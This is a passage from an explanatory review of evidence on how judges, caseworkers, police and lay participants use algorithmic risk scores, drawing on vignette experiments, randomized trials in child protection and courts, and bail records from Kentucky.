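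A less worrying explanation for most of the loan result is that participants may have compared applicants with one another and rejected the weakest fifth or so, regardless of their estimated risk. A score that lowered all the risk estimates would then have left rejections unchanged, and Green and Chen's method would measure this as greater aversion to risk. This does not explain why the accuracy of decisions also fell slightly, from 72.2% to 70.5%. Whichever explanation is right, the score in the loan experiment improved people's predictions but not their decisions.

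### What online workers can and cannot show

Participants do not seem to act consistently on the percentages they give. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, showed 531 online workers profiles of 40 people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. For each person, participants estimated the chance of re-arrest within three years and predicted, yes or no, whether it had happened. Their bonus depended on both answers, so they should have said yes whenever they put the chance above 50%.

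Only about a third of them always did so. When participants put the chance below 50%, they still predicted a re-arrest 26% of the time, and most did not apply any fixed cut-off. Overall, they predicted a re-arrest for 59% of the offenders, but only 42% were re-arrested. Their yes-or-no answers were about 57.5% accurate even with the model's help. The model was about 66% accurate, and answering no every time would have been right in 58% of cases.

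People can also seem to rely on a score considerably when they are asked for percentages but very little when they are asked for yes-or-no answers. Some of Fogliato and colleagues' participants answered once, saw the model's estimate and then had a chance to revise. On average, they moved their percentages 37% of the way towards the model. But they changed only about 10% of their yes-or-no answers, and their agreement with the model rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%.

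Fogliato and colleagues did not find the racial difference that Green and Chen had reported. Unlike Green and Chen's, their model included race as an input, to stop it from overestimating the risk for white offenders relative to Black offenders. They also used a much stricter significance level, 0.001. Green and Chen's difference in influence (p = 0.02) would not have met it, although their finding about departures from the model easily would have. The effect appeared in two experiments by one team but not in one by another, so it is probably best to treat it as a possible risk that depends on the model and the setting.

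Inattention is another problem. Of the 1,438 workers who tried the survey, about 900 failed a check on whether they were reading the profiles. Those who passed spent a median of ten seconds on each assessment, while a screening team in the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied has about fifteen minutes per report.

### Judges, civil servants and police officers

In the best-known experiment with judges, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges to sentence a hypothetical defendant. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or well off and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. According to Green and Chen's summary, seeing the assessment made judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one.

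This may happen because a judge who is thinking about blame sees poverty as a reason for leniency, while a judge who is thinking about risk sees it as a sign that the defendant will offend again. But Green and Chen point out that this kind of experiment cannot separate a change in how risky the defendant seems from a change in how much the risk matters. They make the same objection to a smaller experiment, in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a risk assessment.

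Researchers who study civil servants often look for *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information suggests that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made a hypothetical staffing decision about teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The prediction conflicted with other evidence in the file. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, but they may have trusted both sources too much.

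The second experiment also tested for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. Participants did this about equally with the algorithm and the human expert. The third experiment repeated the test with civil servants and did not find it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination because the Dutch government had recently had to answer for the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that civil servants differ from the public in other ways, or that the earlier result was due to chance.

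In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and adding an explanation did not increase their trust.

This may sound like closed-mindedness, but it is partly reasonable. Suppose an officer and a system each choose correctly between two options 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. When they agree, they are both right with probability

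$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3} \approx 84\%$$

When the officer and the system disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, so she should trust the system more when it agrees with her. But if she follows only advice she already agrees with, she will make the same decisions she would have made without the system. This protects the public from the system's mistakes but also prevents the system from correcting hers.

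In a more encouraging study from Catalonia, Manuel Portela and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the tool that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. Participants included crowd workers, students and practitioners in data science, criminology and social work, and professionals who use RisCanvi at work. Every group made more accurate predictions with the tool's help, and the professionals generally did better than the others. In group discussions, professionals said they would not want a fully automated system but thought the tool could be useful for training and for double-checking difficult cases.

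*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

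This is more consistent with the police experiment than it first appears. An officer can notice that a recommendation conflicts with her own view of a case. But a recommendation to reject a qualified woman in favour of a qualified man may look sensible, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. Even a conscientious reviewer would have difficulty catching it one case at a time.

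### The average across many experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. In Green and Chen's first experiment, too, participants who saw the model's prediction did better than unaided participants but worse than the model.

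Combining people and AI tended to give better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The combination also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

Participants in a lay experiment on re-arrest have little information that the model lacks, so the model will usually be more accurate. A caseworker has also read the allegation, so these experiments don't show that a caseworker with a score will generally do worse than the score alone.

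Extra information will not help much if people intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

### What hypothetical cases leave out

The most basic thing missing from experiments that ask people to predict re-arrest is the sentencing decision, which also depends on the seriousness of the crime. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with judges' decisions in the same Pennsylvania cases. Each additional level of seriousness in the state's sentencing guidelines was associated with 63% higher odds that the judge would incarcerate the offender, but only 5% higher odds that participants would predict a re-arrest. Among people charged with drug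 offences, judges incarcerated 68% of those facing a felony charge and 21% of those facing a misdemeanour, although the two groups had nearly the same re-arrest rates, at 47% and 45%. If an experiment scored these decisions as predictions of re-arrest, much ordinary sentencing would count as error.

Vignettes also leave out the people around the decision-maker. Nobody in Green and Chen's experiments heard a defence lawyer argue, had to persuade a colleague or worried about a newspaper story. This could bias the results in either direction. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory implies that fear of blame pushes officials towards the recommendation, so an anonymous experiment might understate how closely they follow it. But a caseworker who has to justify her decision to a team may read the file more carefully and find good reasons to depart from the score. Discussion can also change which scores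 matter. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of real discussions that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores.

Experiments are also short. Green and Chen's participants used a score for about twenty minutes and never saw it again. Wang and Baiocchi cite evidence that people who see an algorithm make mistakes early on may become sceptical and rely on it too little later. A caseworker may remember one bad score for years, but a participant who sees 25 profiles and no outcomes never finds out which scores were wrong.

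Green and Chen accept that their participants are not judges but think lay experiments are still worth running. Judges are prone to many of the same biases as the public, and finance professionals show some of these biases more strongly. An online experiment is also quick, cheap and harmless, whereas the records of a working tool may reveal a problem only after it has affected thousands of people. This is a good reason to use vignettes to look for possible problems before an agency installs a tool, but a much weaker reason to use them to estimate how large those problems will be.

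Results from real decisions can look quite different. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. Beside each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, produced by one of two equally accurate models chosen at random. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. If officers had been as easily influenced as participants in many online experiments, applicants randomly assigned the higher of their two scores should have had a clear advantage.

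Which model produced the score had almost no effect on the admissions officers' decisions, even when the models disagreed substantially. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off at any stage. University admissions work differs greatly from child protection, and an officer might respond more to a score that predicts harm. Every application in the experiment came with a score, so the experiment cannot show how the officers would have decided without one.

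## Randomized trials in working agencies

Researchers have run at least five randomized trials of risk scores or similar predictions in child protection, courts and employment services. New Zealand's child protection agency also ran a close imitation of such a trial, using its own social workers and composite cases.

The trials' results differ a good deal. In a large Colorado county, teams given a risk score investigated no more high-scoring children than teams without one, yet children's outcomes, as measured by hospital records, improved. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors given a score placed more high-risk children in foster care. Swiss caseworkers mostly ignored the predictions they received, and a Wisconsin judge's decisions hardly changed when the judge was given a score.

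### What each trial randomized

The Colorado trial that Grimon and Mills report ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Software assigned each household to one of two groups at its first report in the trial. Screening teams opened the same program for every report, and it showed them either the children's scores or nothing. Teams were supposed to record the scores or the words "No Score" in their notes, so they had the same prompt to check the program for both groups. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again, which happened often, with children in the trial averaging 2.2 reports each.

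Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman studied a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, where the trial randomized by team and day. Grimon and Mills point out that each new report therefore gave a family another chance of coming before a team with scores. If teams have scores on half of all days, a family with three reports has only a one in eight chance of never meeting such a team. This seriously weakens comparisons of what happens to the children over the next year, because much of the comparison group eventually meets a team with scores too, but it doesn't affect comparisons of the decisions teams make on a given day.

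Randomizing in groups also costs precision, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. With $m$ people per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, a sample of $n$ people is worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent people. Grimon and Mills assume an average of two children per household and a correlation of 0.4, which makes their 4,681 children worth about 3,340. If the county had randomized by team and day, with (say) twelve children per team and a correlation of 0.1, they would have been worth about 2,230. The pandemic disrupted the Douglas County trial as well, and it ended up with too little statistical power to detect effects on children.

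In Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly selected share of arrest cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) published the first analysis of the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Researchers can learn a fair amount about this judge from hundreds of cases, but nothing about how much judges differ, and another judge might have trusted the tool far more.

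In the Swiss trial, Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner (2009) randomized the caseworkers, much as Wang and Baiocchi now recommend. They gave half the caseworkers in several employment offices a system that predicted how each job seeker would do after each available programme, so it estimated the benefit of each option as well as the risk. The other half chose programmes as before.

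*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the newest trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the usual case records.

The New Zealand exercise was a simulation rather than a live trial. In June 2016, 54 social workers spent a weekend day at the national contact centre, on double pay, reading 27 summaries that the project team had assembled from old cases (Rea and Erasmus, 2017, *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project*). The team randomly split the social workers into two halves, which took turns seeing a score, so each social worker saw 12 scores.

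### Whether decisions changed

Colorado's teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. In another 11%, they tried to look it up but the system failed to show it. The true rate of use is probably a little above 73%, since some teams will have read a score without recording it.

Even so, the score had no visible effect on the share of children the teams investigated, which stayed at about 30%, or on how long the teams talked. More surprisingly, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate with or without the tool. One reason is that state law makes the current allegation decisive, which the score does not include.

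In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found that the children at highest predicted risk were placed in foster care more often and received more services, while little changed for the rest. In Douglas County, Grimon and Mills reported that teams discussed reports for slightly less time and that investigation rates changed somewhat. Researchers have also studied transcripts of the teams' discussions, which give more detail on how they used the score.

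Imai and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on the Dane County judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using the method that cancels out the unknown errors, found no clear improvement in the accuracy of those decisions. In Switzerland, most caseworkers ignored the system. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner concluded that caseworkers with full discretion need stronger incentives to use such a system. Stronger incentives would raise uptake, but so few caseworkers followed the predictions that the trial could not show whether doing so would have helped job seekers.

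In the New Zealand study, social workers recorded a decision, then saw the score and could revise their decision. They changed about 15% of their decisions (roughly 97 of 648). About three quarters of the social workers changed at least one decision, but only 13% changed four or more. All but two of the changes went in the direction the project team expected, and nobody downgraded an obviously dangerous case because of a low score. Across all scenarios, the effect on decisions was not statistically significant.

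Rea and Erasmus regard this as evidence that social workers would use the score in a "safe" and "expected" way. It is weaker evidence that the score would help. The cases were composites, so no real child's later life could show which decisions had been right, and the project team had to estimate the scores with a cut-down version of the model. The training had told participants to "seriously consider" action when the score was high, so a move towards a high score may partly reflect that instruction. Participants also responded slightly more to high scores than to low ones, and a live tool with this effect would increase referrals.

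On records from 2014, the New Zealand model was about six percentage points more accurate than the agency's own decisions, which were right about 60% of the time. But Rea and Erasmus had to infer the right answer from whether the agency intervened further or received another report within two years. The model would also have referred more Māori children, and they could not explain why. The exercise did not show that social workers could use the model's greater accuracy to make better decisions. Social workers often disagreed about the same case, and the score did not reduce their disagreement.

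| Trial | Assignment and sample | Use of the score | Effect on decisions | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (Grimon and Mills) | Household; 4,681 children | Recorded in at least 73% of eligible discussions | No change in the number of investigations or in their relation to the score; signs of better targeting | Harm index down 0.05 standard deviations; injury admissions down 21% (p = 0.07) |
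| Northampton County (Baron and colleagues) | 4,752 child referrals | Supervisors received it with the case records | More placements and services at the highest predicted risk | Fewer later maltreatment referrals |
| Douglas County (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman) | Team and day | Available to teams on assigned days | Slightly shorter discussions; some change in investigations | Too little power to tell |
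| Dane County (Imai and colleagues) | Arrest case; one judge | Judge received it in assigned cases | Little overall change; no clear gain in accuracy | Little change in defendants' behaviour |
| Switzerland (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner) | Caseworker | Largely ignored | Little change | Could not show the effect of following the predictions |
| New Zealand (Rea and Erasmus) | Social worker, alternating by case; 54 people, composite cases | 74% changed at least one decision | About 15% of decisions changed; overall effect not significant | None to measure |

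### Children's health in Colorado

The Colorado trial is the only one of the child protection trials with medical evidence on whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills obtained statewide hospital and emergency room records and counted six kinds of visit that earlier research links to maltreatment. They left out visits in the first 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to medical care.

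| Visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

All six fell, but none of the changes is significant at the usual 5% level. To get a more precise answer, Grimon and Mills combined them into a harm index:

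$$H = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{x_k - \bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is a child's number of visits of type $k$, and $\bar{x}_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation in the control group. The researchers then rescaled the index so that its standard deviation in the control group is 1. Dividing by $s_k$ gives rare types of visit as much weight as common ones. This makes sense if a confirmed case of maltreatment is worse than an ordinary urgent admission, but it also lets a few unusual children influence the result.

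The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). This is an intention-to-treat effect. If the score could help only where a team recorded it, the effect in those cases was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.050/0.73).

The fall of 0.05 standard deviations is an average across a sample in which most children would never have gone to hospital for these reasons anyway. It is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and the others, whose index was 0.46 standard deviations lower. The uncertainty matters more than the size of the effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.1 to almost exactly zero. For injuries, it runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%.

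Both groups made about as many hospital visits overall, and lower-priority visits were, if anything, slightly more common in the group with the score, so those families do not seem to have simply stopped going to hospital. Children whose teams tried to see a score and couldn't did no better than the control group, as one would expect if the score itself was helping.

The most striking result is that access to the score lowered a child's chance of being in the 1% with the highest harm index by 60% (p = 0.004). In a sample of 4,681, the top 1% is about 47 children, roughly 31 in the control group and 16 in the treatment group. Grimon and Mills did not plan this comparison in advance, and their cost estimate depends on it. They estimate that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment, saving the public at least $62,500 per child, against a cost of about $280,000 over two years.

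### How firm the Colorado result is

The February 2026 version of the paper reports a 21% fall in injury admissions, replacing the 29% reported in earlier versions. It also corrects two other findings. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities across four groups combined, but this came from an error in how a statistical command handled the data. Another draft suggested that the score made teams slightly less inclined to investigate high-risk children. That result disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool.

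Corrections like these suggest that the researchers are honest, but they also show how much results of this size depend on choices about the sample. The main effect persists in most of the paper's alternative analyses, including several that combine the six outcomes differently. It is weakest when each hospital visit counts only once, even if it fits several of the six categories (p = 0.10).

The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record their plans before they see results, gives some protection against choosing analyses to fit them. The original plan already included hospital visits. Grimon and Mills specified the hospital analyses in detail in September 2022, six months after the trial ended but before they received the linked records. They later added the harm index, which combines the outcomes, and the analysis by gender. They also changed their standard errors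 to group cases by household instead of by team and day, a reasonable correction because the trial randomized households.

The plan originally included two more groups, one given a score with an explanation and the other given only an explanation. The partner organization considered this unfeasible, so the trial cannot show whether teams would have done better if they had known why a score was high.

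The randomization also went wrong in places. The organization running the software accidentally overwrote some assignments, and Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children affected. After an attempted repair in March 2021, children with no listed mother were assigned one at a time, but the whole family was put in the score group if any child was assigned to it. Three such siblings had a one in eight chance of ending up in the control group instead of one in two, so Grimon and Mills adjust for the number of siblings. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the score group during the trial. Under the extreme assumption that none of them had harmful hospital visits, the estimated effect shrinks to 0.041 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

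That organization, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, built the tool and supplied the scores and the random assignments. Its leader, Rhema Vaithianathan, also leads the wider research programme that includes the study, together with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The AEA RCT Registry entry also listed an investigator at AUT, the Auckland university that hosted the centre, until a 2022 update removed that person. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, and a Princeton research centre paid for the project. The hospital records came from the state's hospital association, and the developers had no access to them, so the developers' involvement is less worrying for the outcomes than for the assignments. A repeat by a team unconnected to the tool would still be very valuable.

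### How the same number of investigations could prevent more harm

Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams choose better among children with similar scores. This may explain how it could have kept children out of hospital even if teams investigated the same number of children as before, and no more of those with high scores.

The main evidence comes from children whose reports the teams closed. The agency did not investigate these families, so any difference in the children's later health should reflect which reports the teams chose to close. When teams had the score, the harm index for this group was 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among children the agency investigated, caseworkers found an injury in about 11% of cases when teams had the score and 6% when they did not. The tool did not show investigators the scores, so they had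 no obvious reason to look harder.

A third test concerns children with scores of 16 to 20. Without the tool, teams had been investigating the healthier children, whose harm index over the previous six months was 0.24 standard deviations lower than that of the children whose reports they closed. With the tool, the two groups were about equal, which is an improvement but still no better than chance on this measure. The teams could not see medical records, so the improvement would mean that they had become better at inferring danger from the report.

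According to Grimon and Mills, the score helped teams judge new allegations by saving them the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed. In the teams' notes, references to siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% of cases, and words about timing, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. These are small changes in ordinary words. The screen also listed a separate score for each child, which could by itself have led note-takers to mention siblings more often.

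The benefits were concentrated in harder cases. About half the children had notes with signs of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations for these children but did not fall for the rest. The pattern was similar for cases discussed for 15 minutes or more. This fits the idea that the score relieved overloaded teams, but it could also be that only the harder cases had any harm to prevent.

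The explanation also requires investigations to do a great deal of good, as some arithmetic shows. Teams closed about 70% of reports. Randomization makes the two groups of children equally at risk overall, so if the closed cases were 0.06 standard deviations safer with the tool, the investigated ones must have started out

$$0.06 \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.14$$

standard deviations worse off than the investigated children in the control group. But for the overall fall to be 0.05, they must have ended up about 0.03 *better* off. Investigations would therefore have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per investigated child than they did without the tool, which is more than a third of the gap between children who entered foster care and everyone else. This could happen if investigations rescued a few children from extreme danger, which would fit the result for the top 1%.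 It could also happen if chance had exaggerated one or both of the estimates. The trial cannot rule out either.

### Why Northampton looks different

The Northampton result looks more like what a developer would hope for, since supervisors did more for the children with the highest predicted risk. But if the score predicts foster placement, as the Colorado score does, more placements at high scores show that supervisors responded to the score, not necessarily that they chose the right children. If supervisors would normally place 48 of every 100 children with the top score, but place 55 when they see the score, the model's predictions of placement will look more accurate for that group, even if the seven additional children would have been safe at home.

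The fall in later maltreatment referrals is better evidence because supervisors don't decide whether someone calls the hotline. But how often people report a child depends on who sees the child as well as on how the child is doing. A family that receives services has more professionals watching it, which could lead to more reports. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents, so there may be fewer reasons for anyone to report them. In Colorado, new reports fell by about 5% overall, with reports from the police falling by 12.5% and reports from school staff rising by 7.6%, but none of these changes was significant.

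The patterns probably differ partly because staff saw the score at different stages. Colorado's teams saw it when deciding whether to investigate, but the investigators, who would later recommend services or foster care, did not. Baron and colleagues studied investigations, where a supervisor's extra scrutiny comes much closer to those decisions. The law may also matter, since a supervisor with an open case has more room to act on a high score than a Colorado team with only a new allegation.

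The results of the two trials may also differ less than they seem to. About 3.5% of the Colorado control group entered foster care, and the estimated effect of the tool was a rise of 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 1.7. A rise of 1.7 points would increase placements by almost half, so the Colorado trial is not good evidence that a score leaves placements unchanged.

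### Race and the Colorado screening decisions

When Colorado's teams did not have the risk score, they investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. The gap was widest among children with below-median scores, at 60 points in Grimon and Mills's text but 43 in their regression table. The gap almost vanished when teams had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

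This finding would be important if it held up, because the usual fear is that a model trained on past decisions will make disparities worse. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared contain as few as 23. In a group of that size, one child changes the investigation rate by over four points, and a single family can change it by much more because siblings share a decision. The analysis that Grimon and Mills registered in advance, which uses the full score from 1 to 20 instead of splitting it at the median, gives an estimate in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

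Harm also seemed to decrease most among girls and among Black, Hispanic and low-income children, which would have narrowed the health gaps by 55% to 82%. None of these changes in the gaps was statistically significant either. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes, but that does not mean the score narrowed them.

### Whether the algorithm would have done better alone

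Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. State law ruled out a direct test, so they based the comparison on the control group's records. They compared the teams' actual decisions with those of a hypothetical agency that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores.

Where the teams and the imaginary agency agree, the records show what happened to the child. For children whom the teams investigated but the algorithm would not have, Grimon and Mills assume that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which strongly favors the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they try a range of possible benefits, none large enough to put a child's hospital visits below zero.

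Even with these generous assumptions, the algorithm did not outperform workers with the score, as long as an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. Workers with the score did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the comparison gives no reason to automate the decision, but it doesn't prove that the workers were better. Training and team discussion may also have contributed to the workers' performance, so an agency without them could get a different result.

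Decisions based on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of Hispanic and low-income children considerably more often than workers' decisions did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm in those groups.

The researchers also asked whether the county should require an investigation for the highest scores, as Allegheny County does by default unless a supervisor overrides it. When the teams could not see the score, children with a score of 20 whose reports they closed had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Requiring an investigation would probably have led to some of these children being investigated. When the teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). The teams still closed some reports on children with the top score, but apparently on the safer ones, so a compulsory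 investigation would have had much less harm left to prevent.

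## Records of judges and detention officers using scores

Few courts have let researchers randomize the use of a risk score, and the Dane County trial had only one judge. But courts keep records of thousands of bail decisions, often with the defendant's score and any later missed court dates or arrests. Researchers can learn a good deal from these records when something other than the defendant's risk, such as the date of the arrest or which judge is on duty, determines who gets a score or recommendation.

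| Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Defendants arrested just before and just after a tool arrives | Nothing else that affects decisions changed at the same time |
| The change among defendants who get a new recommendation, minus the change among those who don't | Without the recommendation, both groups would have changed equally |
| Defendants just below and just above a cut-off | They are alike except for what the tool tells the judge |
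| Judges who draw their cases from the same pool | Chance decides who gets which judge, and researchers can estimate how detained defendants would have behaved |

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by CarlyWill Sloan, George Naufal and Heather Caspers, compares people booked into jail in a large Texas county just before and just after it adopted a risk score. After the change, judges released more people without requiring money, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Both changes occurred mainly among poor defendants. Violent re-arrests did not increase, though non-violent ones may have risen slightly. The weakness of this design is that counties usually make other changes when they adopt a score. If a county also trains its judges and tells them that the jail is too full, the comparison will measure the combined effect of all three.

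### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Researchers can separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it in Kentucky, because the state already had a score when it introduced recommendations. In 2011 it became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, as part of a package meant to reduce incarceration and its cost, according to The Intercept (2020). From June 2011, the law also recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 case in which a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

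Kentucky judges usually set bail over the phone, in a few minutes, after a court officer describes the case. At the time, the officer worked out the score from twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, and 2 points each for earlier misdemeanour convictions, a missed court date and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Someone with all four had 13 points, which counted as moderate risk. An earlier felony conviction added one point and made the defendant high-risk. The judge heard the risk level but not the number of points.

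About 90% of cases were low- or moderate-risk, but before the law, judges had released only about a third of these defendants without money bail. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4. The law covered scores below 14, so the legislature evidently wanted judges to be more lenient.

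Albright examined more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and found that release without money bail rose from 31% to about 46% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. It hardly changed among high-risk defendants.

She also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below it than for those just above it. Part of this gap was unrelated to the recommendation, because defendants just above the cut-off also had the "high risk" label and more often had a felony conviction. These differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Of the defendants just above the cut-off, 16% avoided money bail, so the remaining 6.2 points are a relative increase of almost 40%.

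A complication is that the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. To find out how many judges had already been using it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing this boundary changed decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. If $\omega$ is this share, the smallest effect of the recommendation that fits her assumptions is

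$$6.2 - \frac{1-\omega}{\omega} \times 6.5$$

With $\omega = 0.8$ this is 4.6 points, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by roughly 30% to 40%.

This range depends heavily on the 80%, which is imprecise because the data cover less than three months before the law. If the true share were 50%, the lower limit would be about zero. Another of Albright's checks, on people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points, is more reassuring. Judges could see that these defendants were low-risk without being told, yet the share released without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

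### Cover for a decision that goes wrong

Judges in Kentucky mostly knew the risk level already, so a recommendation should have had little effect if it only gave them information. Albright thinks it worked by reducing judges' liability for mistakes. She told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". McLaughlin and Spiess similarly theorize that disagreeing with a recommendation has a downside for the person deciding, but Albright puts more emphasis on the protection a judge gains by agreeing.

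In her model, the judge requires money bail when

$$P(\text{misconduct}) \times c_m > P(\text{jail}) \times c_d$$

where $c_m$ is the blame for misconduct by someone released without money bail, $c_d$ is the cost to the judge of jailing someone, and $P(\text{jail})$ is the chance that a defendant given money bail will stay in jail. Suppose that this chance is 50% and that the judge regards the blame as five times as bad as jailing someone. She will then require money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, her threshold rises to 20%. She will now release a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although she has learned nothing new about him.

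Albright's results are good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but the records do not show judges' motives, and other explanations also fit the results. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and some may have followed it to avoid doing so, even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Others may have thought they ought to follow the legislature's advice whether or not anyone would blame them.

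Elections can also help test the theory that judges follow recommendations to protect themselves, because they expose judges to more blame without changing the tool's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little. This fits the theory, but judges who became tougher on everyone before an election would also have detained more high-risk defendants.

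Immigration officers also seem to respond to a tool's recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool that advises officers whether to detain the people they arrest. In June 2017 the agency stopped it from recommending release for anyone. Officers could still release people, but they mostly kept following the tool. According to Albright, David Hausman (2024) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that the release rate fell by half. She points out that the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of the recommendation. Officers may also have taken the change as a sign that their superiors wanted fewer releases. In either case, the agency would have cut releases by changing the tool's settings, without anyone showing that the people arrested had become more dangerous.

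### Effects that fade

The response to a new tool may not last. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million Kentucky cases to follow the 2011 law for longer than Albright did. At first, judges considerably changed how they set bail, but they gradually returned to their old habits.

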